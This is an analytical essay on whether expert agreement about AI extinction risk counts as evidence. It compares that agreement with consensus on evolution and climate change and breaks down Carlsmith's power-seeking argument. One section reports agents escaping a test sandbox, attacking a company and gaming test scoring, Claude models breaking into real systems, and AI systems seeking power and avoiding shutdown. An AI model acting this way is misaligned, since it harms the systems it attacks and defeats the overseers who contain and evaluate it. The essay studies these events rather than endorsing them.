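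The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 participants. With a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 3.3 independent experts. Ten of them would count as 2.7, and an eleventh would add about 0.05. The total can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is about 3.33 however many experts take part. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. With a correlation of 0.01, the same 2,778 people would count as about 97 independent experts.

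Biologists share textbooks and teachers too, so their numbers alone can't make their agreement on evolution strong evidence. The reliability of each independent opinion also matters. As a rough illustration (the formula is for estimates, not votes), 3.3 independent votes from people who are right 60% of the time give a likelihood ratio of about 4. If they are right 90% of the time, each vote multiplies the odds by 9, and the ratio is about 1,400.

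### When knowledge is the best explanation

Miller treats a consensus as a fact that needs an explanation. The experts might agree because they know the claim is true. Or they might have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time off a stopped watch, or a shared prejudice might have misled them all. They might also have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists signed a joint report on the biological effects of radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

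Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

First, the experts must share standards of evidence, formal methods and a basic picture of what they are studying, which he calls social calibration. Otherwise they can endorse the same sentence and mean different things by it. In 1994, for example, governments at a United Nations population conference in Cairo approved a text that left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. The philosopher Peter Vickers had a similar problem when he tried out a survey for measuring scientific consensus, according to an article in Coda Story. Some of his colleagues argued that grass has objective properties, including its color, while others held that only light exists in a physical form, so their answers were nearly useless as data on agreement.

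Experts can meet this condition without agreeing on everything. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics, and Miller would limit the consensus to what that mathematics expresses. Similarly, in Pew's survey, 90% of AAAS members attributed evolution to natural processes and 8% thought that a supreme being guided it. Biologists in both groups can date fossils and compare DNA sequences in the same way, so the consensus covers the claim they both accept, that living things evolved.

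The second condition is that varied lines of evidence all seem to agree. If several kinds of microscope show the same pattern in a sample, the pattern is probably real, because different instruments are unlikely to produce the same flaw. Miller asks only for apparent agreement because scientists have no single accepted method of weighing different kinds of evidence. The condition is met if all the available evidence seems to support the claim and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.

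Fossils, genetics and biogeography (the study of where species live) could each have refuted evolution:

- **Fossils.** If paleontologists had kept finding mammals in rocks older than the first fish, the proposed order of descent would be wrong.
- **Genetics.** Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes and the other great apes have 24. If they share an ancestor, two of its chromosomes probably fused in the human line. Geneticists found the remains of such a fusion in human chromosome 2, which has sequences in its middle that normally cap the ends of chromosomes.
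- **Biogeography.** If species descend from earlier ones, their ancestors must have been able to reach the places where they live. Hawaii has no native frogs, which can't easily cross an ocean, although frogs have thrived there since people introduced them. If species simply appeared wherever conditions suited them, Hawaii should have had frogs all along.

A mistake in dating rocks would not explain the remains of a fusion in a human chromosome or the absence of native frogs from Hawaii. If each of the three results were only ten times as likely with evolution as without it, and the possible errors were unrelated, all three together would be 1,000 times as likely. Evidence of this kind makes each biologist more reliable. It also makes their errors less correlated, because a paleontologist and a geneticist are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

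Agreement among a diverse group of people can't replace diverse evidence. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker proposed that a consensus indicates knowledge if the group is large, nobody coerced it, and its members share no bias or interest that could explain their agreement. Miller offers peptic ulcers as a counterexample. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused them, and several unrelated influences sustained that view. In 1954 a prominent scientist published a study that seemed to rule out bacteria. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies could sell antacids to the same patients for years but antibiotics only once. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria that cause ulcers and then cured himself with antibiotics, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize for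 their work on the subject.

The third condition is social diversity, which Miller defends with a thought experiment. Suppose several kinds of study all find that passive smoking is harmless, and then you learn that tobacco companies helped to fund every one of them. The lines of evidence still seem to agree, but the funding now explains their agreement better than knowledge does. A consensus that also included researchers without such funding would rule out that explanation. Diversity also protects against influences nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a clinical trial. The consensus on evolution includes religious believers and atheists, and scientists in countries whose governments are hostile to each other.

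One objection is that science produced good theories for centuries while excluding most of humanity. Miller replies that some of the agreement among those scientists was weaker than it looked. For example, researchers long overlooked the egg's active role in fertilization because they imagined it as passive. That reply explains some errors, but not how such narrow groups got so much else right. How much diversity matters probably depends on whether the excluded people would have seen the subject differently.

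In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes argues that scientific claims earn trust by surviving critical scrutiny from people with different backgrounds and assumptions. Evolution survived a serious objection from physics. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that the planet was probably too young for natural selection to have produced its present species. Darwin had no good answer, and the objection stood until the twentieth century, when radioactive dating showed that the Earth is billions of years old.

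### Can a few dissenters strengthen a consensus?

Finnur Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that agreement among 100 experts out of 100 is often less convincing than agreement among 95, although Condorcet's reasoning implies that it should always be more convincing. Unanimity, he argues, raises the suspicion that the experts copied each other. In the early 1900s, several French physicists reported observing N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that their eminent colleague René Blondlot claimed to have discovered.

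In Dellsén's example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. She thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink, meaning that nearly all of the other 49 adopted the majority view. Otherwise, each of the 49 judges independently and accepts the theory with a probability of 90% if it is true and 10% if it is false. If the theory is true and there is no groupthink, about 44 of the 49 should accept it, for a total of 95. The chance that all 49 accept it is only 0.6%, so if all 100 experts agree, groupthink becomes a plausible explanation for the agreement. Dellsén calculates that the theory gets the most support when 95 experts accept it, and about as much support when all 100 accept it as when 86 do.

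To see how this works, suppose that groupthink leads to unanimity half the time and to a total of exactly 95 one time in a hundred, whether or not the theory is true. (Dellsén uses a full curve of probabilities here, so these numbers only illustrate his argument.)

| Experts who accept the theory | Probability if it is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 18.3% | 0.01% | About 1,800 |
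| 100 of 100 | 1.07% | 0.5% | About 2 |

The ratio of about 1,800 depends on the assumption that experts who think for themselves will practically never agree on a false theory. But they might if they all rely on the same misleading evidence, as the ulcer case suggests. If there is a 1% chance that such evidence would lead exactly 95 independent-minded experts to accept a false theory, the ratio falls to about 18.

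Dellsén excludes from his argument claims that experts are very unlikely to get wrong, such as that the Earth is roughly spherical. Human evolution is probably one of these, so the 2% of AAAS members who reject it neither strengthen nor weaken the evidence much. But he applies the argument to climate change, citing a 2013 study in which 97.1% of the abstracts that took a position endorsed a human cause. He thinks this is plausibly stronger evidence than 100% would be.

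Whether dissent is evidence of independent thinking in a field depends on why the dissenters object. If an industry pays a few scientists to object, they will do so even when the rest of the field has fallen into groupthink, so their objections don't show that anyone else is thinking independently. Sincere critics with good arguments are more useful, because the majority has to answer them. *Should We Aim for Consensus?* similarly argues that the authority of a scientific conclusion depends on the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that a minority others can't dismiss improves that deliberation.

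### The 95% threshold and continental drift

Most readers can't judge how well a field deliberates. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, offers them a simpler rule. A claim is future-proof, meaning it will last as long as science does, if at least 95% of the relevant scientific community would call it a scientific fact and that community is large, international and diverse. He says that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. One of his examples is that humans evolved from fish. He advises people to rely on what scientists think instead of trying to analyze the evidence themselves.

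Pew's 98% is consistent with evolution satisfying the rule but doesn't quite show that it does, because everyone in the sample belonged to one American association and the survey didn't ask whether evolution is an established fact. Whether human-caused climate change meets the threshold depends on which scientists count as relevant. Agreement was 93% among working Earth scientists with doctorates, which is below the threshold, and 98% among the most specialized climate experts in the earlier survey, which is above it.

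The rejection of continental drift is an obvious challenge. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents were once joined and had since moved apart. Most geologists rejected the idea for decades, then accepted a version of it in the 1960s after studies of the sea floor. Vickers himself, in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, lists the opposition to drift among the views that science has completely overturned.

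A defender of Vickers's rule can reply that the opposition to continental drift never met the rule's conditions. It was strongest in the United States, while Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain supported drift, so the agreement wasn't fully international. Oreskes, who wrote a history of the episode, traces much of the American resistance to local ideas about how geologists should reason. The evidence didn't all point the same way either. Wegener had matched fossils and rock formations on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and his opponents had to explain the fossils with land bridges that had supposedly sunk without trace. Many geologists may also have been unconvinced by drift without regarding fixed continents as established, and the rule applies only to claims that scientists positively assert.

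This is a good defense of the rule, but it benefits from hindsight. Nobody polled the world's geologists in 1925, so we can only judge from the historical record whether 95% of them would have called fixed continents a fact. Ulcers are a harder case, because the mistaken view lasted about thirty years and Miller describes it as a genuine consensus. A defender of the 95% rule has to say that too few researchers would have called the acid theory a fact, or that the community wasn't diverse enough. If every overturned consensus is judged afterwards to have missed the threshold, the rule's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. Vickers's proposed Institute for Ascertaining Scientific Consensus could help, because a poll taken now would record the level of agreement before anyone knows which claims will fail.

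## Does agreement about AI risk meet the same conditions?

Vickers's 95% rule needs a statement that scientists can accept or reject. A median of 5% doesn't meet that condition, because researchers who answered 0% or 50% don't share that estimate. To check for consensus, a reader has to turn the survey answers into claims and count how many people accept each one.

| Claim | Share of AI Impacts respondents who accept it |
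|---|---|
| The chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment is above 1% | About 75% (2024) |
| If HLMI exists, the chance of an extremely bad outcome is at least 5% | 58% (2023) |
| The chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 10% | 51% (2024) |
| The same chance is at least 25% | 26% (2024) |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 70% (2023), 72% (2024) |
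| Slower AI progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future | 35% (2023), 34% (2024) |

The 2023 shares come from Grace and colleagues and the 2024 shares from Portfolio, except the first, which follows from Hanania's remark that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less. None of the claims has close to 95% support. The two with the most support are that the risk is not negligible, if the threshold is 1%, and that safety research deserves more priority.

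*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat. As part of its support, it cites the 2023 finding that 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, which means the other 62% gave them a lower chance.

Support for safety research is also weaker evidence about extinction than it looks. The survey defined such research as any work aimed mainly at minimizing the potential risks of AI systems, so a respondent worried only about discriminatory hiring software could favor more of it. In the same 2023 round, 55% of those asked said people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

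Another question described an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those problems.

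Specialists in AI risk don't agree on which danger is the most concerning either. The 272 experts in the MIT Delphi study each chose their top three concerns from a list of 24, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8% of their lists, according to the Australian trade press report *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* from IDM.

### Evidence on the early steps

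Miller's conditions for a consensus that indicates knowledge include varied lines of evidence that seem to agree. Such evidence now exists for some parts of the argument for AI risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press summary of an investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's scoring worked and get around it. This behavior is close to what Russell described. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own AI tools had carried out hacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10%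 chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The L.A. Times adds that AI systems in research studies have shown tendencies to seek power, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Experiments and accidents support the claim that AI systems sometimes act outside the limits their makers set. The extinction question involves a much stronger claim, which depends on three things nobody has observed: AI systems becoming capable enough to threaten humanity, people failing to stop them, and the result being extinction or a permanent loss of control.

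*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines the last step. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived, so an AI-driven process that destroyed the world's institutions would need a further mechanism to eliminate the survivors. Extinction could also happen without a collapse first. The point about survivors doesn't apply to disempowerment, which doesn't require anyone to die. Some optimists in the L.A. Times article doubt an earlier step. They expect even the strongest AI to need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make dangerous attempts easy to stop.

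The steps observed so far settle little about the overall risk, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced systems will act against their makers' intentions. If they do, she gives a 50% chance that they become capable enough to threaten humanity, then 40% that people fail to stop them, and then 25% that the result is extinction or permanent disempowerment. Multiplying these gives a 2.5% chance of that result. If the incidents of 2026 raise her first figure to 95%, the total rises to 4.75%, and even certainty about the first step would only raise it to 5%. The incidents may reasonably change her later figures too, since agents that slip out of a test environment are some evidence about how well people can contain stronger ones. But researchers disagree about how far to extrapolate from a break-in at a software company to a contest with a superhuman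 system.

They also lack shared standards for classifying the incidents they have already seen, which was another of Miller's conditions. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that in July Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in which Claude models attacked real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. At the time, the company called them operational failures more than alignment failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits regards the incidents so far as generally a security matter, although he thinks alignment looks much harder to work on. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne is less reassured, because existing defenses were developed against human attackers,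 and thousands of agents working together may eventually get through them.

When researchers disagree about why an AI agent broke into a company, they have no equivalent of the laboratory tests that paleontologists can use to date a rock. Most researchers surveyed don't expect one soon. In 2023, 61% of AI Impacts respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices.

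### Many answers from few sources

Researchers' answers vary widely, which shows that they aren't all repeating one number. It doesn't show that they think independently, because their errors can still have a common source, such as an argument most of them have read or an assumption that comes with training in computer science.

Each person's answer may contain a private error and a shared error that is the same for everyone. The 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023 have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so if the private errors were unrelated, the random error in the mean would be about 23/√1,321, or 0.6 points. Averaging would not reduce the shared error. We also couldn't detect it from the spread of the answers, because adding ten points to every answer would leave the spread unchanged.

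Contacts between the people who warn most publicly about AI risk are easy to trace. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, had worked at OpenAI before. Irving, who puts the risk at about 50%, has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SMARTmania describes a series in which the nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former staff of those three companies about their fears. The organizers acknowledge that they found people through their own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to accept, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so twelve such interviews contain fewer than twelve independent opinions.

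An experiment on AI systems shows how closely respondents can agree without any independent observation. In November 2026, Kauk put the AI Impacts general question, word for word, to 241 large language models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval, a likely cause and a short explanation, without web access. Kauk ran every model five times at each reasoning setting it offered.

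At default settings, the models' estimates had a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for humans. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the human figure. Models released on or after March 5, 2026, agreed more closely with each other than older models did, but their estimates weren't higher.

Kauk writes that the answers "are not independent judgments", though someone who saw only these figures could mistake them for a remarkable expert consensus. The models learned from overlapping text, which probably included published polls on this question, and their developers then trained them in similar ways. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of the explanations. If the correlation between the models' errors were 0.9 (an invented figure), 241 models would be worth about 1.1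 independent ones under Clemen and Winkler's formula.

The study shows that close agreement among hundreds of respondents can add almost no information beyond what their common sources already contained. It doesn't show that 10% is wrong, since a copied estimate can still be a good one. It also doesn't show that human researchers copy each other to the same degree, and the much wider spread of their answers suggests that they don't.

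More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, and simple copying doesn't explain this so well. A typical model's estimate rose from about 7% at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. Capable models may reason better about the danger, or they may have absorbed more writing by people who worry about it. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, which is weak evidence against the first explanation. Kauk proposes a more direct test, which is to withhold published estimates from the training data and see whether the models still answer about 10%. He used a single English prompt and one commercial interface, so other wordings might produce different numbers.

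### Reports, panels and conferences

Climate scientists have an institution for finding out what they agree on, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how it works. Governments and organizations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. The authors join one of three working groups, on the physical science, the impacts of climate change, or ways of limiting it. They meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. If they can't, they report the uncertainty in standard terms that correspond to ranges of probability, and they can set out alternative interpretations and record dissent. Outside experts review the drafts in several rounds.

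The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, who has won computer science's highest honor, the Turing Award, led 96 experts in writing the first full edition, published in 2025. Thirty countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations nominated its advisory panel. A second edition followed in February 2026.

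Bommasani considers the report the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy, but its main purpose differs from the IPCC's. Its writers can identify an existing consensus but don't run a process for reaching one. They may also use sources that no journal has peer-reviewed, if they judge them high-quality. That makes sense when much of the evidence comes from companies and changes within months, though readers then depend more on the writers' judgement.

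Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the largest of the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample, should organize the missing process. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so it could include far more of the field than a report team can. He wants pilots modelled on the IPCC, with room for debate and dissent, and he doesn't expect researchers to agree on everything. (He wrote before the United Nations formed its own scientific panel on AI, which takes the IPCC as a model.)

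The obvious worry is industry influence. Bommasani notes that AI companies supply many of NeurIPS's attendees, some of its leaders and much of its funding. He thinks the conference could manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic. A conference can easily reassign a paper when the reviewer knows the author, but barring everyone who works for an AI company from a discussion of AI policy would exclude many of the best-informed participants.

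A process like this could help a lot in assessing claims about present systems, such as whether developers can reliably keep agents inside a test environment. Researchers could agree on definitions, compare results and say what they still dispute. It could help much less in estimating the probability of extinction, because discussion can't supply the missing observations. Repeated meetings also bring people's opinions closer together, which makes those opinions less independent. The IPCC accepts this loss of independence in exchange for scrutiny, but it has decades of measurements to scrutinize.

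### What does a signature show?

Without such an institution, people often cite open letters as evidence of agreement. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Bill Gates. More than 300 AI scientists signed the statement.

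The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%. It is also a recommendation, so a person might agree that the risk is real but refuse to sign because other problems seem more urgent. A list of signatures also doesn't show what share of experts agree. If all 300 scientists had been among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited in 2023, they would have made up about 1.5% of that group, but nobody knows how many of the others saw the statement, disagreed with it or never heard of it.

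In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a longer statement about the automation of AI research. It had 1,171 signatories by the end of the month, and CBS News counted more than 1,300 in September. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories see "a real risk" that progress accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they want the U.S. government to support international work on the tools needed to pace that progress.

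The main text does not mention extinction. It also does not call for slowing down now, although the L.A. Times described the signatories as urging the government "to coordinate a global slowdown". The wording leaves room for different views, as the signatories' personal comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google begins with the possibility that AI will be as transformational as electricity, and asks for assurances on governance, safety and the public interest. Their signatures count equally, but as with the governments in Cairo, people can support the same text while meaning rather different things.

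Even so, *Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence than the 2023 statement on the narrower question of automating AI research. Its signatories do that research and can see how much of it machines already do. They come from rival companies, so loyalty to one employer can't explain why they agree, though they still share an industry and many of its assumptions.

### Insiders who warn

In September 2026, Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused his two former employers of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger agreed with him in the post that contained the estimate of over 10%, and added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Within days, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field had backed Coxon, including the safety researcher Paul Christiano,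 who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Hinton has separately put the odds that AI kills everyone above 50%.

These warnings can be read as statements against the speaker's interest, which courts and historians tend to find more credible. Coxon gave up a job, and Hubinger told the public that his employer had no plan for the problem he works on. Peter Hall observes that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's post. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that Coxon also denied that the fear is "a marketing stunt" and claimed that executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

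Others suspect that alarm about AI serves the companies that build it. In the same article, the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, thought some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as OpenAI and Anthropic approach stock market listings. Warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is powerful. The L.A. Times reports another suspicion, that established companies want regulation because it would keep out new competitors. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told her Palisade interviewer that people should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

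The theory that AI warnings are marketing explains a chief executive's warning better than it explains a resignation letter, and it hardly explains the warnings of Hinton and Bengio, who have no commercial AI product to sell. If money can bias people toward alarm, it can also bias them toward reassurance, because AI companies lose business when governments restrict them.

Selection is a more serious problem than dishonesty. People who already fear advanced AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and they often need a reason to stay. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced that risk. A survey of people selected this way would find high estimates even if the risk were low.

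Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Disagreement over these dangers was one reason the founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic, so its senior staff were worried before they had any of Anthropic's information. Their greater concern may therefore not come from being better informed. In the much broader AI Impacts sample, seniority made little difference to how likely researchers thought extremely bad outcomes were.

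Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading companies employ 5,000 people who might resign in public alarm, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so if the risk is low and a 1 in 100 chance if it is high. The chance of at least one such resignation is 99.3% if the risk is low and almost exactly 100% if it is high, so the fact that at least one person resigned has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The number of resignations would be far more informative, since we would expect about five if the risk is low and about fifty if it is high.

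This calculation treats Coxon as a random employee, which ignores anything he knows that outsiders don't. Insiders' extra knowledge is mostly about how fast the research is going. In a follow-up post, Hubinger described the risk from current models as "low" and said he worries about superintelligence arising when AI systems improve themselves, which is "happening faster than we thought". Anthropic's own August risk assessment also mentioned early signs of a possible acceleration. Insiders' views on the pace of research deserve weight because they have data that others lack. But they have the same arguments as everybody else about whether a superintelligent system would go on to kill everyone. A person's willingness to sacrifice a career for those arguments shows sincere belief but doesn't make them right.

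### Disagreement in a young field

Some people who consider the danger extreme accept that experts disagree but give the disagreement little weight. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, presents the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. By contrast, according to the page, roughly 100 of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that nuclear war posed a substantial risk of global catastrophe.

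The page's writers concede that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who still argued about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a bomb. They argue that AI is different because companies can train ever more capable systems without understanding how they work. The equivalent in physics would be growing ever larger nuclear weapons while still disagreeing about why any of them exploded.

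If researchers in an immature field would disagree however great the danger was, their disagreement doesn't support the common inference that the danger is small. It isn't evidence that the danger is great either, because disagreement is about equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The page's writers acknowledge that the disagreement doesn't establish the book's thesis.

The field's immaturity could still matter, because ignorance of how AI systems work is a reason for concern if building powerful things without understanding them is dangerous in general. That is an argument about engineering, and a reader has to assess it as one. The experts' failure to agree adds no support to it, since they disagree about this argument too. The nuclear comparison is also inexact. Nobody polled the Manhattan Project scientists, so "100 of 100" is a guess, and by the end of the war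 they had seen what one of their bombs did to a city.

The table sets the three subjects side by side.

| | Human evolution | Climate change | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim with most support | Humans evolved | Human activity is warming the climate | The risk is above 1%; safety research deserves more priority |
| Level of agreement | 98% of AAAS members | 87% of AAAS members, 93% of working Earth scientists with doctorates | About 75% and 72% of AI Impacts respondents |
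| Shared standards | Common methods for dating rocks and comparing DNA | Common physics and methods of measurement | Common tests of present systems, but no agreed way to get from their results to a probability of extinction |
| Evidence | Fossils, genetics and biogeography, each able to refute the claim | Temperature records, ice cores and the measured effects of greenhouse gases | Experiments and incidents on the early steps, arguments alone on the later ones |
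| Possible sources of shared error | Few that would affect all three kinds of evidence | Some shared models, checked against measurements | Shared arguments, reading and employers, with no outcome yet to check them against |
| Institution that assesses agreement | None with that task, and little need for one | IPCC | None yet; the International AI Safety Report synthesizes evidence |

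## Which parts of a risk estimate are empirical and which are philosophical?

A survey records a respondent's final percentage and very little about how she reached it. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published the reasoning behind his own estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered one route to catastrophe, in which people build AI agents with faulty goals, the agents seek power because it helps them pursue those goals, and people permanently lose control of them. He split this scenario into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

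| Premise | In plain words | Probability | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Developers can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what power over people would allow it to do | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
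| Major harm | Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he might add a point or two for similar scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That estimate has no deadline and isn't limited to power-seeking, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figures.

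### Five kinds of question

Some of what Carlsmith had to estimate is empirical, and researchers can check it soon. They can test how well AI systems plan, and anyone can see whether companies pay for systems that can plan. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises as claims that evidence can bear on. It includes the claim that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test existing models for this knowledge.

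Other points are empirical, but nobody can check them in advance. One is whether people could contain AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith notes that this sum is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion by one estimate. Humanity can remain firmly in charge after a disaster of that size, but there are no cases from which to estimate how often it would lose control.

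Conceptual questions concern what a word covers. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares definitions of misalignment, some of which apply to a system's goals and others to its behavior. He notes that a system would count as misaligned if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The meaning of "takeover" also varies. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include cases in which people voluntarily hand decisions to AI to save money or keep up with competitors, while Carlsmith's argument covers only power that AI systems gain in unintended ways. Two people who foresee the same gradual handover could therefore give very different probabilities of a takeover.

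Evaluative questions concern how good or bad an outcome would be. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilization could realistically reach. Applying that definition requires a view about what makes a future valuable. Thorstad lists several reasons to deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Some philosophers think that creating happy people doesn't make the world better, so failing to create them is no loss. Others expect that our descendants would suffer, or that our successors would be wiser and more numerous than we are.

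Even the catastrophe premise is partly empirical, because it depends on what AI systems would do with the world. Carlsmith doubts that all very intelligent systems would arrive at the same, objectively right goals. He argues that if someone programs a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to discover that it ought to win.

Finally, there are epistemic questions about how to reason without a record of similar events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). One popular approach is to compare humans with chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith calls this comparison suggestive but "far from airtight" because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Humans can also shape the systems they build, whereas chimpanzees did not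 influence human evolution.

Predicting the political response to AI involves a similar choice between comparisons. Carlsmith cites climate change as a reason for pessimism about international cooperation, but one of his reviewers objected that far more people can emit carbon than could build advanced AI. Carlsmith also gives hopeful examples, such as the limited spread of nuclear weapons and the rejection of human cloning. These comparisons are all based on facts, but the facts don't determine how much weight each deserves.

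Epistemic questions affect all six premises. The table sorts the rest.

| Premise | Checkable soon | Empirical, but not checkable before the event | Conceptual or evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | What AI systems can do in tests | Little, since building such a system would settle it | What counts as planning or as understanding power |
| Incentives | What companies build and customers buy | Whether narrow tools will stay good enough for most tasks | When a set of narrow tools amounts to an agent |
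| Alignment difficulty | How often present systems pursue unintended goals | Whether today's safety methods will work on far more capable systems | How large a flaw in a system's goals has to be |
| Major harm | Damage from incidents so far | Whether people will respond to early warnings | Whether faulty goals or careless staff caused the damage |
| Disempowerment | Very little | Whether people could regain control | How much influence people must lose |
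| Catastrophe | Very little | What the systems would do with their power | Whether that future would be much worse than one under human control |

People often leave the conceptual and evaluative parts of a risk estimate unstated. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies the premises of arguments about AI from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. About 41% were factual and 28% were claims about causes. Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises and 39.7% of their definitional ones implicit, so the paper had to supply them. Survey respondents who give only a number explain even less than these speakers did.

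### What Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about

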